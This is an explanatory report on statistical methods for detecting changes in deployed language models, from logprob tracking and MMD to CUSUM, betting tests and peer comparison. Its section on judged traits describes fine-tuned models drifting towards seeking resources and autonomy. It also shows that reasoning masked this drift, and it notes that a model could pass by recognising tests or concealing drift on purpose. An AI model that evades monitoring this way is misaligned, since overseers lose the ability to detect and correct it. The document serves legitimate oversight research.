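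At the prices above, B3IT's fifteen requests an hour cost $2.20 a year. Model Equality Testing at temperature zero costs $67 for roughly the same accuracy. Logprob tracking costs $0.14, but that covers one request an hour instead of a complete set. Ten new logprob requests every hour would cost about $1.40, which is closer to the cost of B3IT.

Border inputs are specific to a model. Compared with other prompts, a border input at one endpoint had 2.4 times the odds of being a border input at another endpoint serving the same model, but only 1.07 times the odds at an endpoint serving a different model. When a system's peers run other models, an observer therefore needs separate prompts for each model and can compare how far each system has moved from its own reference, but cannot compare their answers directly.

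### Comparing whole answers

Logprob tracking and B3IT look only at the start of an answer. Model Equality Testing, by Gao and colleagues, compares whole texts, and it works on any endpoint and with any prompts, including those that a particular user cares about. To look for a change over time, the observer collects answers to the same prompts in two periods. A function k(y, y′) measures how similar two answers are, and the distance between the periods is the maximum mean discrepancy:

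MMD = mean k within period 1 + mean k within period 2 − 2 × mean k between periods

Gao and colleagues' preferred k counts the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same token. Suppose the answers are "the cat sat" and "the cat ran" in the first period, and "the dog sat" and "a dog sat" in the second. The two answers within each period match in two positions. The four pairs of one old and one new answer match in 2, 1, 1 and 0 positions, an average of 1. The distance is 2 + 2 − 2 × 1 = 2. With enough answers, the distance would be close to zero if nothing had changed. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

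The choice of k determines which changes the test can detect. If k records only whether answers are correct, the test finds only changes in accuracy. If k counts only pairs of identical answers, the test would find any difference given enough answers, but long answers hardly ever repeat, so a small sample may contain no identical pairs. Matching by position lies between these and works well with few answers. However, if a model starts to open its answers with "Sure", every later word moves by one position and most of the matches with old answers disappear, although the content may be the same.

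A single test is cheap. At the most expensive endpoint in the study, continuing 25 short Wikipedia texts ten times each cost $0.14, and the longest tasks cost $0.93. Repeating the Wikipedia test weekly would cost about $7 a year. The $146 figure is for running a round every hour.

The smallest change the test can detect is less clear. Its median power of 77.4% covers alterations including watermarks (hidden statistical patterns that mark text as a provider's own) and different degrees of quantization. The test had much less power against the mildest quantization, which stores each weight in 16 bits instead of 32. Cai and colleagues then tried the test on quantized versions of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and its power stayed below 20% and was usually near 5%, no better than chance. Gao and colleagues had tested models of similar size, so the two studies' results are hard to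 reconcile.

Someone who can run the same model locally can also compare the endpoint with that copy. *DiFR (2025)* describes a test by Zhu and colleagues that takes one answer per prompt from the endpoint and typically 100 from the local copy, then checks how highly the local copy ranks the endpoint's tokens. If the two are the same model, these ranks should be evenly spread. The test requires the model's weights, so it can't be used on a closed model such as GPT or Claude.

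Unlike the p-value, the MMD also estimates how far apart two systems are. In Gao and colleagues' data, Perplexity's version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's published weights (an MMD of 0.03) as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. But distance is a poor guide to quality, and for pairs of systems tested on programming problems, it explained only 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between them. Some pairs were far apart but almost equally accurate, often because both systems failed nearly every problem in different ways.

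Simpler features of the text are easier to interpret. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and computed features of each text such as its word count, its vocabulary and how positive its language was. For each feature, they applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old texts have at most 100 words but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap is at least 0.15.

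Word count was the most sensitive single feature. Dima and colleagues tested how small a change it could detect by mixing the output of an older OpenAI model with that of its successor. With 22,000 texts in each collection, word count detected a two-percentage-point difference in the mixture 84% of the time, but never a one-point difference. Even with tens of thousands of texts, this method would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault in its first weeks, when it affected only 0.8% of requests.

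The test was much better at detecting an altered system prompt, which affects every answer. Dima and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write 3,000 book reviews, then another 3,000 after adding to its system prompt an instruction to ignore the sentence "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever". Each review looked normal, but average sentiment, on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.58 to 0.42, far more than chance would explain. When the sentence described the "brightest and happiest" model instead, sentiment also fell, to 0.48. The test detected both additions, but nobody could have inferred what the added text said from the direction of the change.

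### Judged traits

None of these measurements shows whether a system has become more willing to help with a crime or to resist being switched off. To find out, an observer has to ask the system about these things and have someone, usually a judge, read the answers. Kaplan has built a test of this kind with a stated precision.

The basic unit is a stem, a question meant to reveal one tendency, such as whether the model would accept being stopped by its operator. Another model writes six paraphrases of each stem. One battery of 30 stems tests self-interest, meaning whether the model seeks more resources, access or autonomy than its task needs. A second battery of 30 tests whether it accepts human oversight, and a third consists of 35 harmful requests from HarmBench, an existing benchmark. The judge, Llama-3.3-70B, assigns each reply to one of a few categories. Only one category counts as aligned,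 and it excludes hedged answers. In a check of 60 replies, the judge agreed with reviewers on 96% of those that took a clear position.

Kaplan first ran a null test, in which each of 40 model configurations answered every question twice. On self-interest, the two sets of answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of the 40 cases, as expected from chance alone.

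He then created known amounts of drift by fine-tuning two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B, on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that gave subtly harmful advice from 0% to 100%. The main comparisons use the version trained only on correct advice as the reference, which separates the effect of the harmful content from the effect of fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan reports the resolution as the smallest drift that the instrument would detect 80% of the time, which is 2.8 standard errors. The resolution depends on the system. Qwen with reasoning on gives the aligned answer to about 95% of the self-interest questions, so its answers vary little and the instrument can detect a drift of about 3 points. With Qwen's reasoning off, or with Llama, the smallest detectable drift is 6.5 to 11 points. For harmful requests, which have no paraphrases, it is 11 to 23 points.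 Halving any of these figures takes four times as many stems.

A better judge would reduce the noise in the comparisons very little, because the judge accounted for only 2% to 16% of it. When the judge labelled 600 replies a second time, 98.5% of the labels were the same. Most of the remaining noise came from the models' own random variation. Extra paraphrases of a stem also add less information than they seem to, because answers to the same stem tend to agree, so Kaplan treats the stem as the independent unit.

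Changes in rates near zero take far more data to detect. Distinguishing a misalignment rate of 0.4% from 0.9% with 80% power takes about 4,000 independent replies from each version of a model.

Combining traits into one score can also hide a change in one of them. In a preliminary run, Kaplan asked about seven traits and compared the unmodified Qwen with a version trained entirely on harmful advice. The overall score fell by 2.6 points, which was within the noise, but self-interest alone worsened by about 18 points. Kaplan had picked self-interest because it moved, so he wrote new stems for the main study, where the drop was 12 points.

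### How reasoning conceals drift

Qwen3.5-9B can reason step by step before it answers, and users can switch this off. Kaplan measured the same fine-tuned versions with reasoning on and off. The table shows the percentage-point change in the share of aligned self-interest answers, relative to the version trained on correct advice.

| Harmful share of training answers | Qwen, reasoning on | Qwen, reasoning off | Llama (no reasoning phase) |
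|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 | −4.7 | not trained |
| 50% | −0.9 | −15.0 | not trained |
| 75% | −1.2 | −30.4 | −18.6 |
| 90% | −8.7 | −36.1 | −26.5 |
| 100% | −12.1 | −42.9 | −30.6 |

With reasoning on, Qwen appeared unaffected until harmful answers made up 90% of its training data. With reasoning off, the same weights drifted steadily further as the share of harmful answers rose, although the 4.7-point drift at the lowest share is too small for the instrument to measure reliably. Medical advice followed the same pattern, with the model trained on 75% harmful answers responding harmfully to 2% of new medical questions with reasoning on and 42% with it off.

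Kaplan also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. At the 75% dose, a measure of power-seeking taken from these activations had moved 71% of the way to its final value, which matches the result for answers given without reasoning. Outside observers cannot take this measurement on a closed model. It is also not specific to harm, because training on correct advice alone moved it about twice as far as adding harmful content did.

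In a separate run, a little reasoning was enough to cut the 75% version's drift from 21 points to 5. The model could reason for at most 256 tokens and was usually cut off before it had finished. When Kaplan replaced the reasoning with 256 tokens of repeated dots or a repeated stock sentence, the drift was 15 points, compared with 23 without filler in that run. He treats the filler result as exploratory because the difference from no reasoning was clear in only one of four comparisons.

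In the three runs, the same 75% version without reasoning drifted by 30, 21 and 23 points. The drift is therefore well established, but its size is much less certain.

Kaplan also had the judge label the end of the reasoning, and under 2% of replies had misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer. This suggests that the model rarely reasons its way to a selfish plan and then gives a respectable answer. He offers other explanations. The training examples contained no reasoning, so they may mainly have changed how the model answers directly. Reasoning may also restore some of the effect of the original safety training, which would explain why real reasoning worked better than dots. A third possibility is that reasoning pushes every version towards 100% aligned, which makes differences harder to see, but this could not account for 30 points. Fine-tuning on examples that include reasoning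 would test the first explanation, but nobody seems to have done it with these models.

In the same results, the share of aligned answers from the version trained on correct advice rose from 84% with no reasoning to 97% with up to 4,096 tokens of it. This complicates monitoring, because a provider that lowers the default reasoning effort, as Anthropic did in Claude Code in March 2026, could make a judged trait drop by several points without changing the weights. An observer who can set the reasoning effort should hold it constant over time and measure both with and without reasoning. Readings of the unmodified Qwen also differed by up to about 3 points between servers.

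A second, more elaborate judge, which graded replies from 1 to 7, did not help. For the 75% version with reasoning on, it measured a change of only 0.02, because 97% of the reference replies already had the top grade. Counting unfinished answers is much simpler and did detect a change. The unmodified Qwen almost never used up its 8,000 tokens before answering, while the version trained on correct advice did so at least once on 30% of the questions. This count needs no judge, but it does not show how the model has changed.

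Two judge models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how likely they were to come from a test, so a model that behaves well only when it recognises a test could pass. Within the self-interest battery, answers to the stems that looked most like tests drifted no less than answers to the others. This is mildly reassuring for accidental drift, but not for a model that conceals drift on purpose. The study covers only two small models and drift that Kaplan caused himself, and nobody has yet tried the instrument on a provider's real update.

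### Sensitivity and meaning

Kaplan's version trained on correct advice illustrates the trade-off. It was trained twice on 6,000 examples, and logprob tracking can detect a single ordinary training step. Kaplan used LoRA, which is harder to detect, but after so much training logprob tracking would very probably have raised an alarm. On self-interest, the share of aligned answers with reasoning on barely changed, from 95.6% before the training to 96.6% after it. An observer who relied on that battery would have called the alarm irrelevant. But with reasoning off, the same version's refusal rate for harmful requests was 31 percentage points lower than the unmodified model's. This was not a planned comparison, though earlier research had found the same side effect of harmless fine-tuning. A judged trait is informative only about the questions in the battery, while logprob tracking and B3IT also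 react to changes nobody thought to ask about.

The price difference is large. Kaplan's three batteries contain 395 questions, and each model answered every question twice. If replies averaged 500 tokens, the 790 replies would cost about $4.70 at $12 per million tokens, excluding the judge. Measuring one endpoint daily would cost about $1,700 a year, and long reasoning would multiply that.

Chauvin and colleagues suggest running logprob tracking continuously and triggering a more thorough test when it detects a change. The thorough test needs answers from before the change, which cannot be collected after the alarm, so the observer has to put the full set of questions to the system at intervals while nothing seems wrong and store the answers. Kaplan recommends keeping every reply so that a better judge can grade it later. Stored replies also let one version of a judge grade the old and new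 answers together, so a change in the judge cannot be mistaken for a change in the system.

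## How is a sudden break found and dated in a series of measurements?

Measuring a system repeatedly produces a series of numbers, such as one score a day. A changepoint is the date at which the distribution of the series changes. An observer may search a finished record for changepoints, perhaps after users complain, or test each new measurement as it arrives. The same methods work on the target's own scores and on a difference series.

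### Searching a finished record

Suppose that a judge gives a system these scores on twelve consecutive days:

81, 78, 80, 82, 79, 80, 77, 79, 75, 76, 77, 76

Null tests have shown that the noise has a standard deviation, σ, of 2 points. If the observer suspected one date in advance, such as that of an announced update, they could simply compare the average before it with the average after it. Without such a date, they make the comparison for every possible date. For a break after day k in a series of n days, they calculate

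Z(k) = |mean before − mean after| / (σ × √(1/k + 1/(n − k)))

The denominator is the standard error of the difference, so Z(k) gives the gap as a multiple of the gap that noise typically produces.

| Last day before the break | Mean before | Mean after | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 80.3 | 77.4 | 2.35 |
| 5 | 80.0 | 77.1 | 2.44 |
| 6 | 80.0 | 76.7 | 2.89 |
| 7 | 79.6 | 76.6 | 2.54 |
| 8 | 79.5 | 76.0 | 2.86 |
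| 9 | 79.0 | 76.3 | 2.00 |

Z is below 1.5 for the other five dates. Its maximum is 2.89, for a break after day 6. The gap between the averages is slightly larger for a break after day 8, but only four scores follow that date, so their average is less certain.

For a single date fixed in advance, noise pushes Z above 1.96 in 5% of cases. Six of the eleven dates here pass that threshold, but 1.96 is too lenient for the maximum, because the chance that noise produces at least one high value grows with the number of dates tested. A simple correction divides the 5% by the number of dates. This raises the threshold to 2.84 for eleven dates, which the maximum of 2.89 only just passes, and to about 3.8 for a year of daily scores.

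This correction is stricter than necessary, because neighbouring dates share most of their data and their Z values rise and fall together. A permutation test avoids this problem by shuffling the twelve scores thousands of times, finding the largest Z in each shuffled series, and counting how often it reaches 2.89. The test assumes that the noise on one day is unrelated to the noise on the next. If high scores tend to come in runs, shuffling removes them, and the test will report too many breaks.

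### How certain is the date?

The maximum gives a best guess for the date, but in this series a break after day 8 fits almost as well as one after day 6. The score of 79 on day 8 could belong to either level.

A rough way to express the uncertainty is to weight each date by exp(Z²/2) and scale the weights to add up to 100%. This treats all the dates as equally likely before the observer saw the scores. A break after day 6 then gets 32%, one after day 8 gets 29%, and days 4 to 8 together get 91%. Reporting a break "between day 4 and day 8, most likely after day 6 or day 8" would be more accurate than giving a single date.

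A longer record hardly narrows this range. Suppose the levels before and after the break are known, and an observer must choose between the true date and one m measurements later. They choose wrongly if the average of the m measurements between the two dates is closer to the old level. The probability of this is Φ(−√m × d/2), where d is the size of the break in standard deviations and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For a break of one standard deviation, it is 31% for a date one measurement too late, 16% for four and 2% for sixteen. For a break of three standard deviations, it is 7% for one measurement and 0.1% for four. Only measurements close to the break help to date it, so an observer who needs an exact date should probe more often.

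### Several breaks in one record

A system may change more than once. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT and restored the earlier one within days. The simplest method for finding several breaks is binary segmentation. It searches the whole series for the best single break, cuts the series there if the break passes the threshold, and repeats the search in each piece until no further break passes.

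Binary segmentation can miss a short episode, because no single cut separates it from the days on both sides. Suppose a system scores 80 on four days, 74 on two days, and 80 on four more. The best single cut leaves averages of 80 and 78, a gap of 2 points when the real change was 6. Bastian, Kutta and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Time Series for Relevant Changes*, describe wild binary segmentation as an important advance on this method. It runs the same search on many randomly chosen stretches of the record, some of which contain only one edge of the episode.

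Penalised segmentation considers all the breaks together. For each possible set of breaks, it adds up the squared distances between the scores and the average of their segment, then adds a fixed penalty for every break. The set with the lowest total is the answer. With a penalty of 20, the ten scores give these totals:

| Breaks | Squared distances | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.6 | 0 | 57.6 |
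| After day 4 only | 48 | 20 | 68 |
| After days 4 and 6 | 0 | 40 | 40 |

Penalised segmentation finds both breaks, but binary segmentation with the same penalty would stop at the first step because adding one break alone makes the total worse. The penalty has the same role as the threshold in a test, and observers usually set it higher for noisier or longer series.

Checking every set of breaks would take too long for a long record. PELT (Pruned Exact Linear Time) finds the best set without doing so. It works through the series in order, storing the lowest total for the data up to each date. To calculate the next total, it tries each earlier date as the most recent break. If a candidate date s gives a higher total up to date t than the best one found, even without the penalty for the break at s, PELT discards s, because a break at t would always give a total at least as low later on. When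 breaks keep occurring as the record grows, PELT's running time is roughly proportional to the length of the record.

### CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method from factory quality control for testing data as they arrive, one measurement at a time. To watch for a fall, the observer calculates z(t), the number of standard deviations by which today's score is below the usual level, and updates a running sum:

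S(t) = max(0, S(t − 1) + z(t) − k)

The alarm sounds when S exceeds h. Subtracting k each time makes the sum drift back towards zero when nothing has changed. The sum can't go below zero, so a long run of good scores doesn't delay a later alarm. The table shows this calculation for the twelve-day series, with a usual level of 80, σ = 2, k = 0.5 and h = 5.

| Day | Score | z | S |
|---|---|---|---|
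| 1 | 81 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 2 | 78 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 82 | −1.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 79 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 6 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| 7 | 77 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 8 | 79 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 9 | 75 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 76 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 11 | 77 | 1.5 | 5.5 (alarm) |

The alarm comes on the fifth day of lower scores. No single score would have been enough to trigger it, since the lowest is 2.5 standard deviations below the usual level. The sum, S, was last zero on day 6, which gives a quick estimate of when the break happened. The textbook chapter *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II* also gives a formula for the new level. For a fall, it is the usual level − σk − σS/N, where N is the number of days since S was last zero. Here it gives 80 − 1 − 2.2 = 76.8.

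According to Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, k should be half the size of the break that the observer most wants to catch. Among all CUSUM charts with the same false-alarm rate, the one with this k detects a break of that size fastest. The common default of 0.5 therefore suits a break of one standard deviation. A second sum, with the sign of z reversed, detects rises.

### Average run length

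False alarms add up over repeated tests, as *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf* points out, so CUSUM users state the average run length (ARL), the expected number of measurements before an alarm. Documentation from SAS, a statistical software company, describes choosing k and h so that the ARL is long for an unchanged system and short after a break. The textbook chapter gives the following ARLs for a CUSUM that detects both increases and decreases, with k = 0.5 and h = 5. It compares them with those of a Shewhart chart, which raises an alarm when a single measurement is more than three standard deviations from the usual level.

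| Size of break (standard deviations) | ARL, CUSUM | ARL, Shewhart chart |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no break) | 465.4 | 370.4 |
| 0.5 | 38.0 | 155.2 |
| 1 | 10.4 | 43.9 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 2.0 |

CUSUM detects small breaks about four times as fast as the Shewhart chart and raises fewer false alarms. The Shewhart chart is slightly faster at detecting very large breaks, so many factories run both.

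The first row means a false alarm about every 15 months with daily measurements, but every 19 days with hourly ones. Lowering h from 5 to 4 would shorten the delay for a break of one standard deviation from 10.4 to 8.4 measurements, but false alarms would come every 168 measurements instead of every 465. Noise alone reaches the threshold only through a long run of measurements that mostly deviate in the same direction, and each extra unit of h makes such a run much rarer. After a real break the sum climbs steadily, so an extra unit adds only about two measurements to the delay.

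An observer who watches only for falls gets about half as many false alarms as one who watches for both rises and falls, or one in roughly 930 measurements. JMP's *Statistical Details for Average Run Length* (2026) explains that the average run length (ARL) for both directions follows from the ARLs of the two separate sums, because their false alarm rates add up.

An ARL is an average, and individual runs vary widely. With an ARL of 465, roughly one unchanged system in five would trigger a false alarm within the first 100 measurements. The tabulated values also assume that the noise is independent and normally distributed and that the observer knows the system's usual level exactly. The false alarm rate is much less predictable if the observer estimates that level from ten days of scores.

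After a provider claims to have fixed a fault, the observer may want to check quickly whether the fix worked. The textbook chapter describes a head start for such cases, in which S begins at h/2 instead of zero. The head start cuts the average delay for a break of one standard deviation from 10.4 measurements to 6.4 and lowers the ARL without a break only from 465 to 430.

### Page–Hinkley

CUSUM needs a known usual level, which a newly monitored AI system doesn't have. The Page–Hinkley test instead uses the mean of all scores so far. It adds up how far each score falls below that mean, subtracting a small tolerance δ each time, and raises an alarm when the total is more than λ above its lowest point. The total's height above its lowest point follows the same recursion as S, with δ in place of k and λ in place of h.

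AI Stupid Level, a website that continually tests commercial models, applies the Page–Hinkley test to each model's daily median scores (*AI drift detection & LLM degradation monitoring*). It keeps separate series for coding, reasoning and tool use. For coding and reasoning it sets δ = 0.01 and λ = 0.30, values chosen by trying many combinations on past scores. The detector starts once it has ten days of medians.

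A running mean can make a break harder to detect because the mean itself moves towards the new level afterwards. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 without any noise, and a model's score drops by 0.06. With these settings, the alarm would come on the seventh day after the drop if there were thirty days of history, but on the tenth day if there were only ten. A drop of 0.03 after ten days of history would never raise an alarm, because the total would stop growing at about 0.12 as the running mean fell. The test can therefore permanently miss a change that happens soon after monitoring begins, whereas CUSUM with a fixed reference would keep accumulating evidence.

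### Comparing adjacent windows

A simpler rule compares the most recent measurements with those just before them. Chauvin and colleagues used such a rule to track the logprobs of 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each hour, their program calculates the logprob statistic S from the last 24 samples and the 24 before them. It also keeps the running mean and standard deviation of S over 100 samples. It reports a change if S is at least 12 standard deviations above the running mean and greater than 1.0.

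The requirement of 12 standard deviations prevents an endpoint with naturally erratic logprobs from raising constant alarms. The minimum of 1.0 filters out tiny shifts at very stable endpoints, where even 12 standard deviations may be trivial. The rule works only if the running mean and standard deviation are calculated from earlier values. Among 100 numbers, none can lie more than 9.9 standard deviations above their mean, so a rule that included the current value would never raise an alarm.

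A value of 1.0 is a large shift, meaning that the probabilities of the returned tokens have changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average. S also rises gradually after a break, because the recent window at first contains mostly old samples. If the full shift is 2.0, S has reached only 1.0 after twelve hours. The rule is therefore far less sensitive than the permutation test Chauvin and colleagues used to detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory. They suggest CUSUM as a possible improvement.

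The rule flagged 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints had none, while Fireworks' 14 endpoints had nine. Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Without confirmation from the providers, nobody can say how many of the 37 were false alarms or how many smaller changes the rule missed.

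AI Stupid Level runs an adjacent-window rule alongside Page–Hinkley to catch a sudden collapse within hours. It sends two fixed probes every hour and compares the last 6 and 24 hours with the preceding week. It raises an alarm only if the fall is at least 12 points and the p-value is below 0.01.

### Testing by betting

A p-value threshold is valid for a single test planned in advance. Testing by betting instead gives the observer a measure of evidence to check after every answer. The observer imagines a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets that the system has changed. The bets are fair if nothing has changed, so the expected value of the gambler's wealth is then at most 1. This wealth is an e-value, the name for any non-negative measure of evidence with that property.

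Suppose an endpoint has always answered a border input with token A half the time and token B half the time. Before each new answer, the gambler bets half their wealth on A, which multiplies their wealth by 1.5 if A appears and by 0.5 if B appears. The average multiplier is 1 as long as the tokens remain equally likely. If the endpoint changes and always returns A, the gambler's wealth passes 20 after eight answers, since 1.5⁸ is about 25.6.

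At an unchanged endpoint, the probability that the gambler's wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20, however long the betting continues. This bound is called Ville's inequality. If many gamblers each stopped on reaching 20, and more than one in twenty got there, their average wealth would exceed the 1 they started with, which is impossible in a fair game. An observer who raises an alarm at a wealth of 1/α therefore has a total false alarm probability of at most α, even after checking thousands of times. The bound still holds if the gambler changes the size and direction of the bets in response to earlier answers, as long as they place each bet before seeing the next answer.

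Richter, He and colleagues (2025), in *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models*, turned this into a test for language models. They send each prompt to the original model and the current one, and a scoring program gives both answers a number between 0 and 1, for instance for toxicity. A small neural network φ, trained on the scores from earlier prompts, converts each score into a number between −½ and ½. The gambler's wealth is then multiplied by

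(1 + φ(original score) − φ(current score)) / exp(ε)

With ε = 0, the test checks for any change. If the two models behave alike, the two values of φ are equal on average, so the bet is fair whatever the network has learned. If they differ, the network gradually learns which scores have become more common, and the wealth grows.

A positive ε lets the model change a little without causing an alarm. Richter and colleagues measure the distance between two models as the largest average difference in φ that any allowed network could produce. If that distance is at most ε, the average of the numerator is at most 1 + ε, which is never more than exp(ε). Dividing by exp(ε) therefore removes any expected profit from changes within the tolerance.

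The main experiment used three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, with ten versions of each fine-tuned to remove its safety training. With up to 2,000 prompts and a false alarm limit of 5%, the test detected even the least altered versions of Llama 3 in almost 80% of runs. It needed fewer prompts for larger changes. When unchanged models were compared with themselves, the false alarm rate stayed below 5% after 4,000 prompts. There were only 24 such comparisons per model, so this rate means at most one false alarm for each.

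Richter and colleagues also trained Llama 3 on five groups of harmless tasks, such as mathematics and translation, which made its answers more toxic. They set the tolerance ε to 0.0038, the distance that changing the sampling settings produced, and the test still detected all five versions. As they raised the tolerance towards a version's true distance, the detection rate fell, as intended. For one version, 3 of 24 tests raised an alarm even though the tolerance exceeded the estimated distance. If the true false alarm rate were 5%, three or more alarms would occur by chance about 12% of the time.

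In a translation experiment, Richter and colleagues set the tolerance ε to the distance between Llama 3 with and without worked examples in the prompt. They then replaced Llama 3 with Aya-23-8B, a model built for many languages, whose average translation score was 0.297 compared with 0.168 for Llama 3. The test detected the replacement in nearly all of 32 runs after 100 prompts.

The test needs a program that scores the behaviour in question, and outside observers also need stored answers from the original model. Each stored answer supports only one fair bet, because the network is then trained on it, so the number of stored answers limits how long the test can run. Richter and colleagues warn that the test isn't designed for changes confined to rare prompts, such as backdoors.

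### Betting when the date of the break is unknown

A gambler who starts months before a break tends to lose money in the meantime and has to win it back before raising an alarm. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, use an e-detector, a method from earlier work that starts a new gambler with one unit at every measurement. An alarm sounds when the gamblers' combined wealth M reaches a threshold such as 300. One line updates the total:

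M(t) = (1 + M(t − 1)) × (1 + λ × r(t))

Here r(t) is the return on the latest bet and λ is the share of wealth bet, which Zhou and colleagues set to 0.5. If nothing has changed, the gamblers' expected wealth after t measurements is at most the t units put in. They therefore need at least 300 measurements on average to reach 300 units, which guarantees an ARL of at least 300. Even gamblers who never bet would reach 300 units at measurement 300, because the new stakes add up. This guarantee is weaker than Richter and colleagues' limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm. Bastian and colleagues note that the two kinds of guarantee come from statistical process control and sequential testing, which have developed largely independently.

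At each step, a program finds the most likely date of a break so far, using a version of the maximum test for lists of numbers, and trains a classifier to distinguish the texts before and after that date. The return is the classifier's score for the next text minus its average score for a calibration set, a sample of texts from before monitoring started. Because only this average stands in for the system's old behaviour, the guarantee is exact only for an infinitely large calibration set. In simulations by Zhou and colleagues, a calibration set of 30 texts was enough in every setting they tried. With 10 texts, false alarms came too often when the target was an ARL of 10,000.

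Zhou and colleagues tested several versions of this monitor against others that look for a fixed kind of change:

- In a stream of restaurant reviews, the share that mentioned the restaurant's ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The fastest monitor asked a language model to suggest yes/no questions about what might have changed. It was only slightly slower than a monitor that had been given the true difference.
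- In two streams of bird photographs, the share of birds with yellow bills rose from 17% to 64%, and the share with white crowns from 30% to 95%. The fastest monitor combined the yes/no questions with embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the content of a text or image.
- The third test used a real update to a medical AI scribe, software that drafts notes on patients' visits. The vendor had disclosed little beyond the date, 25 February 2026. Zhou and colleagues monitored how rheumatologists edited the drafts, using notes from the 60 days before and after the update. The adaptive monitors were again faster than the fixed ones, and those that used embeddings did best.

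The questions also showed what had changed at the hospital. For questions about unneeded content in the drafts or its removal, the average share of notes with a "yes" fell from 79% to 60%, and rheumatologists reported that the new drafts were more concise. A fixed monitor can be slow to detect a change even when its designer knows what will change. In the restaurant test, a monitor that looked for text resembling a written description of ambiance was surprisingly slow, apparently because the description did not match real reviews well in the embedding.

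There is less evidence on false alarms than on speed. Zhou and colleagues ran 100 unchanged streams for each of the review and bird settings, but only with monitors that don't use a language model. They argue that the monitors that do use one are equally protected against false alarms because they place bets in the same way. As with any judge, the language model that answers the yes/no questions must stay the same throughout.

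### Testing for changes of at least a given size

With enough data, a test for any change at all will raise an alarm on almost every real system, because nothing stays exactly constant. Bastian and colleagues show this with 50 hours of blood glucose readings from a volunteer with diabetes. An insulin pump kept the levels safe, but four standard monitoring methods all raised an alarm before any reading left the normal range of 4 to 12 millimoles per litre.

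Their own test has a different null hypothesis, which is that the average never moves more than Δ from its level in an initial stable period, however many breaks occur within those limits. As new measurements arrive, the test compares adjacent windows of many lengths to divide the record into stretches with a constant average, then checks whether any stretch differs from the initial level by more than Δ, after allowing for noise. In the glucose data, the test raised no alarm with Δ = 4, but it did with very small values of Δ.

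For an AI system, Δ has the advantage of being in the same units as the score, whereas Richter and colleagues' ε has no obvious meaning for users. An observer could set Δ from known harmless variation. Kaplan's readings of one unmodified model differed by up to about 3 points between servers, so someone using his questions might choose Δ = 3 and count any break of 3 points or less as no change, however precisely it was measured. The test would take longer to detect breaks only slightly larger than Δ, since it has to establish that the excess over 3 points isn't noise.

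## How does comparison with peers show that a break is local?

A changepoint in the target's own scores could come from the target or from the judge, so an observer tests the difference series (the target's score minus a peer's) instead. In the additive model, the difference between systems A and B is

D(t) = [a(A) − a(B)] + d(A)·1[t ≥ τ(A)] − d(B)·1[t ≥ τ(B)] + [e(A,t) − e(B,t)]

Subtracting B's series from A's cancels the shared component c(t). The difference, D, consists of a constant gap between the two systems, noise, and a step wherever one of them breaks. D alone can't show which system broke, because a rise in A has the same effect on D as a fall in B. With several peers, the pattern of steps across the pairs usually shows which system broke.

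### Four systems and six pairs

Suppose an observer sends the same prompts to four systems every day and records the percentage each system refuses. On one date, all four rates go up.

| System | Refusals before (%) | Refusals after (%) | Rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 16 | 6 |
| B | 12 | 14 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| D | 11 | 13 | 2 |

Four systems form six pairs, and each pair has its own difference series.

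| Pair | Difference before | Difference after | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | −2 | 2 | 4 |
| A − C | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| A − D | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| B − C | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| B − D | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C − D | −3 | −3 | 0 |

The gap between the two systems shifts by 4 points in every pair that includes A, and doesn't shift in any other pair. The simplest explanation is a local break of 4 points in A on top of a change of 2 points shared by all the systems. The shared change may have come from a new version of the judge that counts more answers as refusals. An observer who looked only at A would have estimated its break at 6 points.

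The numbers would be the same if a shared change had raised every rate by 6 points and B, C and D had each broken downwards by 4 points on the same day. Differences only show how the systems moved relative to one another, so the observer has to assume that three equal breaks on one day are much rarer than a single break. This assumption is reasonable if different companies run the four systems, but weaker if B, C and D run on the same company's servers.

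Real refusal rates are noisy. If a system refuses a share p of n prompts, the variance of its measured rate is p(1 − p)/n. With 200 answers a day and ten days on each side of the date, n is 2,000. For the pair A − B, the variances of the four rates add up to

(0.10 × 0.90 + 0.16 × 0.84 + 0.12 × 0.88 + 0.14 × 0.86) / 2,000 = 0.000225

The square root is 0.015, so the standard error is 1.5 points and the shift of 4 points is 2.7 standard errors. For the other two pairs with A, the shift is 2.7 and 2.9 standard errors. All three exceed 1.96, the threshold for a date fixed in advance, such as that of an announced update. If the observer searched all 19 possible dates in the twenty days, the simple correction for the number of dates would raise the threshold to 3.0, and none of the three pairs would pass. Subtracting the average of B, C and D from A gives a shift of 3.3 standard errors, because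 averaging reduces the peers' noise.

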